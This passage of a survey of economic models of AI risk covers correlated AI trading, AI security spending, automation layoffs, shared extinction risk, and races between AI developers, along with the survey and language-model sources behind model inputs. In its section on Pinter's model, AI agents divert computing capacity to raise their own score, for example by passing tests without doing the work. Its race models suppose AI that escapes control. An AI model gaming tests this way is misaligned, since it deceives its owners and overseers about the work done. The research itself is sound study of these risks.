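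The paper's main claim about losses, that they accelerate near a threshold, holds. Suppose total ability and the capacity to correct errors are both 1, and a crisis exposes all the debt. The expected loss is then zero at a leverage of 1, 0.45 at 1.5 and 0.98 at 2, and it rises by about 0.5 for each further 0.5 of leverage. But the acceleration comes mostly from the assumption that society can absorb a certain amount of debt without loss. The paper also tries to prove that losses accelerate at every level of leverage, but that proof has the wrong sign for the curvature of the risk function.

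### When use changes only the size of the loss

Shuchen Meng, who wrote *Cognitive Debt*, also wrote a model of AI in financial markets with Chen. In this model, shocks hit the market at a fixed rate that no trader can affect, but how far prices then move depends on AI adoption.

AI trading systems that learn from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If they are all too pessimistic about a company, they sell together and its share price falls. The lower price harms the company itself, for example by making it more expensive to borrow, and the systems then learn from data that seem to confirm their pessimism. If each round of this feedback adds a fraction r of the previous round's error, the total error is 1 + r + r² + …, or 1/(1 − r) times the original one. The fraction is

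r = φρβ/p,

where φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how similar their errors are, β is how strongly a wrong price affects the company's true value, and p is how far an order moves the price.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and put r between 0.15 and 0.35. With these values, the largest losses would be 18 to 54 per cent greater than without AI. They also find that the average similarity between the portfolios of large American investors, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the next six years. The growth of index funds could also have contributed to this rise.

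Adoption can change suddenly in this model. Fund managers risk dismissal if they reject AI and then do worse than their peers, so each has more reason to use it when others do. A slight increase in this pressure can tip the market from low to high adoption, abruptly increasing the size of crashes. Human analysts lose their skills while AI dominates, so returning the pressure to its old level is not enough to bring them back. Ordinary price movements may also become smaller, making the market look calmer even as its worst crashes become more severe.

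The claim that danger accelerates with adoption has two sources. The first is that the multiplier 1/(1 − r) rises ever faster as r grows, and Meng and Chen concede that any model with feedback has this form. The second, their own contribution, is that p falls as adoption rises, which makes r grow faster than adoption. This second effect seems small. If the errors common to AI systems are as large as the normal variation in a share's true value, their formula implies that going from no AI to 70 per cent adoption lowers p by only about 8 per cent.

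The meaning of a fall in p is also unclear. Meng and Chen define p as the inverse of market depth, so a lower p should mean a deeper market, in which orders move prices less, but they describe the fall as a loss of depth. On their definition, feedback becomes stronger as trading affects prices less, which is hard to reconcile with the story about selling.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* also separates the probability of a loss from its size. A firm chooses its level of AI deployment, a, and its spending on defence, d. The probability of a breach is a/(a + d), which rises with deployment because more deployment gives attackers more ways in. The loss from a breach is Sa, where S is higher for firms that are worse at containing breaches and for more capable AI, which typically has access to more of the firm's data and systems.

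If S is above 1, the firm's best spending on defence is a(√S − 1). Substituting this into a/(a + d) gives a breach probability of 1/√S, which does not depend on a. With S = 4, for example, the firm spends as much on defence as on deployment and the probability is 50 per cent. If it doubles its deployment, it also doubles its defence, so the probability stays at 50 per cent while the loss from a breach doubles.

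This result depends on the exponent in the risk function, which determines whether use affects the chance of a breach at all. The paper also considers a case in which attackers' opportunities grow faster than deployment, a. If they grow with the square of a, the probability of a breach becomes √(a/S), and doubling deployment from 1 to 2 raises it from 50 to 71 per cent, even though the firm adjusts its defence.

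The paper's main finding is that better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. In an example with costs typical of health care, raising the AI's capability from 0.5 to 2 lowers the best level of deployment from 1.5 to 1, because the extra security burden outweighs the extra output. In this model, danger reduces adoption only to the extent that the firm itself bears the loss.

The paper assumes that the losses of customers and other outsiders are a fixed multiple of the firm's own. In its financial services example, the two are equal. The firm chooses a deployment of 1.84, whereas a planner who controlled both deployment and defence would choose 0.53 under the paper's formula. A regulator who controlled only deployment would have to cut it to 0.26, because the firm would still spend too little on protecting outsiders. Limiting adoption alone therefore gives up some use of the technology that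 better safety measures would make worthwhile.

The model has only one firm, so it cannot show a breach spreading between companies or one flaw exposing thousands of them to attack. It uses the fixed multiple to represent both effects. In a model with many connected firms, the multiple would probably rise with adoption, and the main task would be to derive it.

### A harm that needs no accident

A technology can also do widespread damage without any random event. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that replace workers with AI and lose customers because the dismissed workers have less to spend. Every firm in the model foresees the loss but keeps replacing workers anyway.

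Suppose that replacing one worker saves a firm s in costs but reduces spending on the industry's products by ℓ. With N equal firms, the one that automates keeps all of s but bears only ℓ/N of the lost sales. Automating also becomes harder as the firm moves on to less suitable tasks, at a rate k. Each firm automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, while the firms' joint profits would be highest at (s − ℓ)/k. The excess is

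ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k.

One of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's examples has seven firms, with k and the wage both set to 1. AI costs 30 per cent as much as a worker, dismissed workers recover 30 per cent of their income, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products, so s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. The firms automate 65 per cent of tasks, although 35 per cent would maximise their joint profits. They lose nearly three quarters of the profit that stopping at 35 per cent would have brought them, and workers' total income falls to about 55 per cent of its original level instead of 76 per cent.

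More competition makes the problem worse because each firm then bears less of the harm it causes. A monopolist would not have this problem. A tax on profits doesn't help because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income supports spending but doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, or 30 per cent of the wage in the example, leads the firms to the level of automation that is best for them jointly.

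Whether firms automate too much or too little depends on what happens to the dismissed workers. If they find jobs that pay 20 per cent more than their old ones, ℓ becomes −0.1. Automation then creates customers, mostly for other firms, so the seven firms would automate 71 per cent of tasks when 80 per cent would be best, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely in the near future, because workers who lost their jobs in past mass layoffs usually suffered large, lasting losses of income.

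The result also depends heavily on two other assumptions. In the basic model, the firms' owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, so money that moves from wages to profits is lost to the industry. Allowing owners to spend there reduces the excess. The firms also produce the same quantity regardless of demand, so lower spending reduces prices but not output. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare by adding wages and profits in money, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. They acknowledge that this understates the benefits when AI also raises output.

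### Many users and one extinction

None of these four models includes the risk of extinction.

| Model | Probability of disaster | Size of the loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cognitive Debt* | derived from reliance on AI and loss of skill | derived from the same choices | repeated crises in which output falls |
| Meng and Chen | assumed | derived from adoption | larger market crashes |
| *The Security Cost of Intelligence* | derived from spending on defence; unaffected by deployment in the basic model | derived from deployment; outsiders' share assumed | costly breaches |
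| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | no random event | derived from automation | lower wages and profits |

The worst of these outcomes would be a severe depression, which people would survive and could respond to. Jones models extinction, as do Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but in their models a single planner makes the choices that determine the risk. Pinter's model of AI agents that divert computing power comes closer, since many separate choices together determine the probability of a loss that hits everyone. But the risk there comes from the agents' diversion, not from the number of adopters.

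The earlier example of two blocs, each with its own AI, extends to any number of users who share one risk of extinction. Like that example, this extension of Jones's first model is not in his paper. The growth rate, the total yearly risk of 2 per cent and the risk aversion of 2 stay the same, but each of N equal users considers only the 2/N per cent risk that their own use adds.

| Number of users | Years of use | Total risk of extinction | Change in each user's expected utility |
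|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (or a planner) | 0 | 0% | none |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9% | −3% |
| 10 | 20 | 33% | −23% |
| 100 | 43 | 57% | −50% |

With 100 users, each keeps using the technology until their consumption is 72 times its original level. By then, extra consumption is worth almost nothing to them, and they stop only because the small risk they add themselves outweighs that benefit. As the number of users grows without limit, so does the period of use, and extinction becomes practically certain. This happens even though every user judges the danger correctly and would die in the disaster too.

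This outcome also depends on the risk function. Suppose instead that one user is enough to create the whole risk, so that it stays at 2 per cent a year until the last user stops. Nobody would want to start first, because a lone user would face the full 2 per cent and, like the planner, find it too high. But if everyone expects the others to use AI for 20 years, each may as well do the same, since stopping earlier would not make anyone safer. Any length of use, including none, can therefore persist if everyone expects it. An agreement to abstain would hold without a tax or a penalty as long as everyone believed that the others would keep to it, whereas each user would have a reason to break it if each added only a share of the risk.

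## Does competition between AI developers raise the risk?

Although nobody in the last example wants to be the first to use a technology that endangers everyone, a developer might, because being first can bring a large reward.

Only a handful of companies or countries develop AI systems, compared with the thousands that typically adopt them, and these developers watch each other closely. A single system from one of them could cause a catastrophe even if few people used it. Economists therefore model developers as players in a race. Each decides how fast or how carefully to work based on what it expects its rivals to do, and the risk depends on these decisions rather than on the number of users.

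### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early model of competition between AI developers. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes how each team in the model starts with a certain capability and gives up some of it for safety. The team with the most capability left wins and builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of s, the AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

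Suppose there are two teams, one ahead by 0.4, and both regard losing as at least as bad as a disaster. The team behind would give up all safety to win. The leader can therefore keep a safety level of only 0.4 and still win, which makes the chance of disaster 60 per cent. If the lead is 0.1, the chance is 90 per cent.

Close races are more dangerous in this model, and Armstrong and his co-authors found that bitter rivals can create more risk when they know each other's capabilities. Emery and colleagues trace this result to the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When they assume instead that a lead only improves a team's chances, public information about capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the losers' systems can cause disasters, because losers tend to cut more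 corners and each team relies on the others to be careful.

### More firms, or more resources for each?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but delays AGI. In this model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom when AGI arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms racing to build it.

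A small model, not taken from their paper, reproduces these results. Each firm puts a share x of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is proportional to x, and if it wins, its AGI causes doom with probability x. Winning safely has a payoff of 1, doom has a payoff of −9 for every firm, and firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. If every firm put all its resources into speed, AGI would arrive after one year on average.

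| Number of firms | Risk of doom | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk of doom with four times the resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | +0.63 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.9% | +0.03 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 5.9% | −0.35 | 6.8% |
| 10 | 6.3% | −0.48 | 7.5% |

Development is faster and less safe when more firms compete, because rivals give each firm another reason to speed up. A single firm gains only time by going faster, but a firm with rivals also takes some of their chance of winning. A 1 per cent increase in speed raises a firm's chance of winning by about 0.5 per cent if it has one equal rival, and by 0.9 per cent if it has nine.

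With five firms, each would be better off if AGI never arrived. But a firm that dropped out would still be destroyed if a rival caused a catastrophe, and it would lose its chance of winning the prize. Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where Bueno de Mesquita adds that it may explain why some AI companies call for regulation while investing heavily in AI. A rule that binds every company removes the pressure on each to keep up.

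The last column of the table shows why extra resources can either reduce or raise the risk. The more resources firms have, the less time they lose by shifting a given share of them to safety. If AGI is worth having on average, firms want to avoid delay, so extra resources make safety work more attractive and reduce the risk. If AGI does the firms more harm than good on average, they benefit from the delay that safety work causes. Extra resources shorten that delay and make safety work less attractive, which raises the risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on risk changes direction exactly at the critical number of firms, which is just above two in the small model.

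Limiting access to computing power would help in a crowded industry but could backfire in one with very few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. Such a model leaves out some drawbacks of consolidation, including higher prices and concentrated power.

The paper also finds that a firm can gain by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its rivals should then slow down too. In the small model, if one of two firms commits to a speed share of 4 per cent instead of 4.9, the other reduces its share to 4.7 per cent. The committing firm's expected payoff rises by about 30 per cent, but its rival's more than triples, so each firm would prefer the other to commit.

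A government could enter the race with its own project that puts safety first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can sometimes improve welfare, by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful. The benefit depends on the project staying cautious, since one more ordinary competitor would make the race riskier.

### The prize and the shared danger

A developer in these models has two reasons to go too fast. It bears only part of the danger it creates, and it wants to win. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates these two reasons. In the model, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys the value of them all.

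In a race between N equal laboratories, each accepts one more month of delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories would accept the delay for a risk reduction of only r. In Gan's main example, with three laboratories, r is 0.25 per cent. Each laboratory deciding for itself requires a further 0.5 percentage points because it ignores the danger to the others, and another 7.5 because it is competing for the prize.

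| Case | Share of computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 75% |
| No advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing either the prize or laboratories' disregard for the danger to others greatly reduces the risk, because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger needs only a third as much incentive to speed up. But the prize's large role partly results from Gan's choice of κ, which he set so that racing laboratories would devote half their computing power to capability. When he lowers the risk of the race from 75 to 25 per cent, ignoring the danger to others becomes the more important cause on average.

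More laboratories raise the risk here as well, though each new one brings its own computing power instead of taking it from a fixed pool. The risk is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five. These figures assume that adding a laboratory does not by itself add danger. If each laboratory does add a fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down in response to a new rival, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five.

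Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one developer. If one of the three laboratories adopts the share that the common rule would set, the others reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed. If it led every laboratory to raise its spending on safety from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, the risk in the model would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. The risk would fall further if the laboratories did not respond by racing faster.

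If laboratories published all capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish with delays and keep some findings private. Published research also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### A loss that drops out of the decision

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues that the threat of even a very large catastrophe would not stop a race if both players suffer the same loss whoever causes it.

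Whichever of two players deploys AGI first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gets its value, V. (In Gan's model π was the prize's share.) Otherwise both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The player prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I.

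Suppose V is 100, I is 10 and the AGI is equally likely to be safe or disastrous.

| Loss in a disaster, D | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |
| 10,000 | −4,960 | −5,000 | 40 |

With D at 1,000, the players compete to deploy as soon as V exceeds 20. A player who could ignore the rival would wait until V reached 1,020, and a planner who counted both players' losses would wait until 2,020. Tan calls the range from 20 to 1,020 the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. A larger D widens this region by raising its upper end.

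A loss that falls only on the leader does not cancel out. If the leader also had to pay a private liability when its AGI was unsafe, the players would wait for a higher V. Tan shows that a liability of 2D would make them wait as long as the planner, but concedes that no company or country could put up that much. A much smaller liability can stop a particular deployment. In the example, where V is 100, a liability of 80 offsets the advantage of leading, since the leader would expect to pay half of it. A liability of 2,000 is needed only to make the players wait until V reaches 2,020.

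The developer must pay the deposit before deployment, because nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan proposes that the developer lose its deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In his equations, however, the developer pays the liability only when the AGI is unsafe. In the example, a deposit of 40 would be enough if the developer were certain to lose it.

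Sharing the prize also reduces the advantage of leading. In the example, neither player would gain by going first if the follower received 40 per cent of V. Tan favours both measures, since a player that fears total defeat may accept a large penalty to avoid it.

The cancellation requires that both players suffer equally in a disaster and that the AGI is equally dangerous whoever deploys it. If each player thinks its own AGI has a 55 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 50 per cent, a loss of 1,000 in a disaster adds 50 to each player's advantage from leading. The fear of catastrophe then makes both players race harder, although they cannot both be right about whose AGI is safer.

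The most important assumption is that if one player holds back, the other will deploy anyway. Suppose instead that holding back gives some chance that nobody deploys, in which case both players get 0. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal. With D at 1,000, holding back is the better choice if this chance is above 8 per cent, and with D at 10,000, if it is above 0.8 per cent.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

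*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that a race to build AI is not a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is high enough. People who think a race is unavoidable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by building AI whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither built it.

If neither player builds, both get 0. If one builds, it gains W when its AI stays under control, and the other loses the same amount. If both build, each has an equal chance of winning. The winner's AI escapes control with probability q. If it escapes, both players lose D. The table gives one player's expected payoffs when W is 1 and D is 9.

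| | q = 5%, rival holds back | q = 5%, rival builds | q = 20%, rival holds back | q = 20%, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −1.40 | 0 | −2.60 |
| Build | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a risk of 5 per cent, a developer does better by building whether or not its rival builds, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, it does better by building only if its rival builds. Game theorists call this second situation a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others. At that level of risk, an agreement to hold back needs trust but no penalties, as in the earlier case where one user creates the whole risk.

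Restraint starts to make sense when the risk of doom, q, reaches W/(W + D), where W is how good winning is and D is how bad doom is. This threshold is 10 per cent in this example, and would be 1 per cent if doom were 99 times as bad as winning is good. The essay is partly a reply to the claim that restraint makes sense only if the risk is well above 50 per cent, which would be true only if doom were less bad than winning is good.

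In the table, as in Tan's argument, D cancels when the rival builds, which leaves (1 − q)W as the advantage of building. D does not cancel when the rival holds back. The two arguments therefore use the same payoffs but differ on what a player should expect from its rival. Tan accepts that players could cooperate before a race begins, but treats the rival's acceleration as given once the race is under way.

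Even in a stag hunt, cooperation can require a lot of trust. With the example's payoffs and a risk of 20 per cent, a player does better by holding back only if they are at least 44 per cent sure that the rival will do the same. The required confidence rises to 90 per cent when the risk is 11 per cent, and falls to 11 per cent when the risk is 50 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a player who starts building may destroy the trust that restraint depends on.

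The essay's conclusion also depends on how the players themselves judge the stakes. If a leader thinks the risk is 2 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that leader is still in a prisoner's dilemma. One reader replied that powerful AI might save its builders from ageing and death, which would make winning far more valuable to them, much as longer lives raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. In the essay's game only the winner's AI can cause doom, but its author notes that if the loser's AI could too, a player might prefer to hold back even against a rival that builds.

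### Slowing down while watching a rival

The players in the essay decide once, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. Safety advances at a fixed speed, and a disaster can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. A disaster would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does.

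Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. If both firms race, their profits each grow by 10 per cent a year. If safety advances at half of full speed and both firms keep pace with it, their profits grow by 5 per cent. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety.

If the hazard rate is below 5 per cent a year, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because they would lose more from slower growth than from the danger. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either racing or pacing can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, although both would prefer to pace. Above 10 per cent, a leading firm that is level with safety would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never did, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium. While the leader paces, neither firm is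 ahead of safety, so disaster cannot happen until the rival catches up and races past.

Greater danger therefore favours restraint here, in contrast to Tan's model. Faster progress in safety also favours restraint, because pacing then gives up less growth. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two limits would fall to 2 and 4 per cent. But pacing has to start in time, because firms that are already far ahead of safety would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, so they keep racing.

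Each firm also needs to see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new systems until release, one that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is consistent with the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information can be dangerous. Their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can use the information to punish a rival that speeds up.

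### What the race models derive

| Model | Probability of disaster | Size of the loss | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | derived from the winner's choice of safety | assumed | not modelled |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | derived from the split between speed and safety | assumed | derived from the same choice |
| Gan | derived from research by all laboratories | assumed | derived from the same research |
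| Tan | falls with time spent on safety, by an assumed formula | assumed | derived as the value of AGI at which players deploy |
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | assumed for any AI that a player builds | assumed | not modelled |
| Fudenberg and Koh | derived from the firms' speeds | derived as lost future profits, which depend on capability | derived from the firms' speeds |

All of these models take the winner's prize as given, although much of a real developer's prize would depend on how many people adopted its product. In Gan's model, if the prize fell from a half to a quarter of the industry's value, with nothing else changed, racing laboratories would cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 8 per cent, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 per cent. A tax on adoption, like the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose, might therefore slow development as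 well as adoption. In Gan's model, the tax would slow development only if it cut the winner's prize by a larger proportion than it cut the business that every laboratory keeps, because cutting both by the same proportion would leave the race unchanged.

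## What evidence supports the numbers put into the models?

Most of the probabilities in these models, including Gan's 75 per cent, depend on inputs that nobody has measured. Some modellers take these inputs from surveys and forecasts, while others make them up, usually with a warning. Pinter asked language models for them.

### Where the inputs come from

| Model | Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
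| Acemoglu and Lensman | growth with the old technology | 2% a year | trend growth in rich countries |
| | extra growth from the new one | 0.6 or 1.8 points | a McKinsey forecast |
| | discount rate | 4% | a 4% risk-free interest rate |
| | chance that the technology is dangerous | 20% | a survey median, doubled |
| | average wait for a disaster | 20 years | authors' choice |
| | damage after a disaster | 1 to 5 times output | authors' choice |
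| | chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% | authors' choice |
| Jones (2023) | value of a year of life | 6 years' consumption | usual valuations of a life |
| | growth with AI | 10% a year | deliberately generous choice |
| | yearly risk of extinction | 1% or 2% | "completely made up" |
| Pinter | diversion, chance and size of a common loss | ranges | language models' answers |

The inputs that describe ordinary economic life mostly have sources. Those that describe the danger mostly do not.

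Even the inputs that have a source fit the models imperfectly. The consulting firm McKinsey forecast in 2023 that AI and other automation would add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth up to 2040. Acemoglu and Lensman could use only the lower half of that range, because their model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which they set at 4 per cent.

They based the chance that AI is dangerous on a 2022 survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk they give as about 10 per cent. They doubled it because they were also interested in lesser harms, but the survey provides no basis for the size of that adjustment. Without the doubling, and with 2.6 per cent growth, their formula would have the first sector switch after about 12 years instead of 18, and the last after 32 instead of 43.

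The assumption that a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster has no source. Doubling the wait to 40 years would make a disaster less likely in any one year, but society would need longer to rule the danger out. The first sector would then switch after 15 years and the last after 51.

Jones's second model calculates the highest risk its planner would accept, which is 4.9 per cent with θ = 2 and 10 per cent growth, so it needs no estimate of the risk itself. Readers can compare that figure with whatever estimate they trust.

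### What do experts believe?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The mean was 18.3 per cent.

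The spread of the estimates matters more for the models than their median does. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the respondents put the chance at 1 per cent or less and a quarter at 25 per cent or more. Under Jones's limit of 4.9 per cent, a planner who believed the first group would use AI, while one who believed the median would not. If AI also halved mortality, the limit would rise to 29 per cent, and a planner who put the risk at 1, 10 or even 25 per cent would use it. The choice would then depend more on how AI affects mortality than on which researcher's estimate is right.

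About 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited responded, and the analysis included 1,580 of these respondents. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts invited people who had published at major conferences or in a leading journal, where those companies now publish less. The wording of the questions also has a large effect on the answers. Respondents thought there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but their date for an even chance that every occupation could be automated was 2098.

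Two later expert panels considered nearer and smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 per cent.

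The other panel was far less alarmed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which makes the overall chance by that year about 16 per cent. The 18 risks surely overlap, and some of them, such as growing inequality, are not single events. Even so, a modeller could justify very different inputs by choosing between the panels.

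*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This view about policy reflects the benefits they expect as well as the danger.

### Asking language models

In Pinter's model, AI agents divert computing capacity to raise a score that their owners do not value, for example by passing a test without doing the work. No data exist on how much capacity agents divert across an economy or how often that leads to disaster, so Pinter asked Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models three times each for plausible values.

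The models had to imagine 10,000 identical software firms in Britain over the year from October 2026, each using the same AI coding agent for 1,000 hours. Pinter asked them three main things:

- how strongly the agent values its score compared with the firm's profit, which most models answered by estimating how much capacity it would divert if there were no common risk
- how likely a common loss, defined as one that destroys at least 5 per cent of annual output, would be if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity
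- what share of their income people would keep after such a loss.

In the twelve central answers, diversion without common risk ranges from 1 to 6.5 per cent, the chance of a common loss at 10 per cent diversion from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent, and the income people would keep from 80 to 90 per cent. When Pinter put each set into his equations, the economy had only one possible outcome in all twelve cases, with low diversion and a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss. In his model, the danger of a common loss leads agents to divert more capacity, which raises the danger further, but with these answers the feedback raised diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

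The models also supplied 36 scenarios, and two pessimistic ones gave chances of a common loss of about 68 and 83 per cent. The scenario behind the higher figure assumed only a 25 per cent chance of a loss if agents diverted 10 per cent of capacity. Pinter's equations implied that agents would divert 61 per cent, which raised the chance to 83 per cent under his risk function.

Pinter also combined two extreme values from within the ranges that one language model had given, a 30 per cent chance of a loss at 10 per cent diversion and people keeping only 30 per cent of their income. With a suitable weight on the agent's score, the economy could then settle either at no diversion or at 28 per cent diversion, where the chance of a common loss would be 63 per cent. No language model proposed this combination, and the exercise does not show how likely it is.

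These numbers are not measurements, because the language models observed no firms or agents. Their answers also used different definitions of diversion. Some counted cheating on tests inside a firm, while others counted interference with systems that many firms share. Pinter could not verify which versions of the models had answered. He also concedes that low diversion is largely an input from the language models rather than a result of his own model. He presents the exercise as exploratory and suggests estimating his model from data on how agents behave.

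Agreement between language models and people would not add much evidence either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a question from the AI Impacts survey. Their figure of 10% equals the median in the newest survey of researchers. But language models learn from text that includes published estimates of this risk, so their answers may repeat the experts' estimates rather than independently support them.

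### Why one probability is not enough

Pinter's question about 10 per cent diversion fixes only one point on the risk function, so the chance of a loss at 2 or 60 per cent diversion comes from the formula he assumed. Every model with a derived risk has this problem, because people's choices move the economy along the risk function, and a single probability is not enough to determine the function's shape.

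Suppose a fifth of firms use AI today and everyone agrees that this creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two invented risk functions fit that estimate equally well. In one, the probability of catastrophe is 0.05X, where X is the share of firms using AI. In the other, it is 0.25X², which might apply if a catastrophe required two firms' systems to interact badly.

| Share of firms using AI | Probability 0.05X | Probability 0.25X² |
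|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 20% (today) | 1% | 1% |
| 40% | 2% | 4% |
| 100% | 5% | 25% |

At twice today's use, the second function gives twice as much risk as the first, but the two already call for different policies today. Suppose a catastrophe costs 10 in the simple economy from the start, where firms' gains from adopting range evenly from 0 to 1. The planner would stop at 50 per cent adoption under the first function and at 17 per cent under the second. At today's 20 per cent, the planner would therefore want more adoption under the first function and less under the second, although both give the same risk. The planner's choice and the size of a corrective tax depend on how much risk the next firm adds, and at today's level that is twice as large under the second function.

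Past years without a catastrophe fit both functions, so the useful evidence is about how risk changes with the number of users of the same system, the amount of diverted capacity or the level of spending on safety, depending on the model.

Experiments can sometimes measure how much AI adds to a danger. The research organisation RAND had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological attack, to test whether a language model would help them. Mouton, Lucas and Guest reported in 2024 that it made little difference, though this result applies only to the systems of the time.

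Experts can also estimate how the risk changes, though they are rarely asked to. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The chances of it happening by 2030 were put at 0.08 and 1 per cent. These estimates are close to what a model of development speed needs. They are less useful for a model of adoption, because the two scenarios differ in what AI can do, not in how many firms use it.

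The Delphi study asked its experts to suppose that governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, the number of risks with a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. This count cannot show how much the steps would reduce each risk, because a risk that fell from 11 to 9 per cent and one that fell from 50 to 9 per cent would both have left the list.

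### What can the attack on Hugging Face tell economists?

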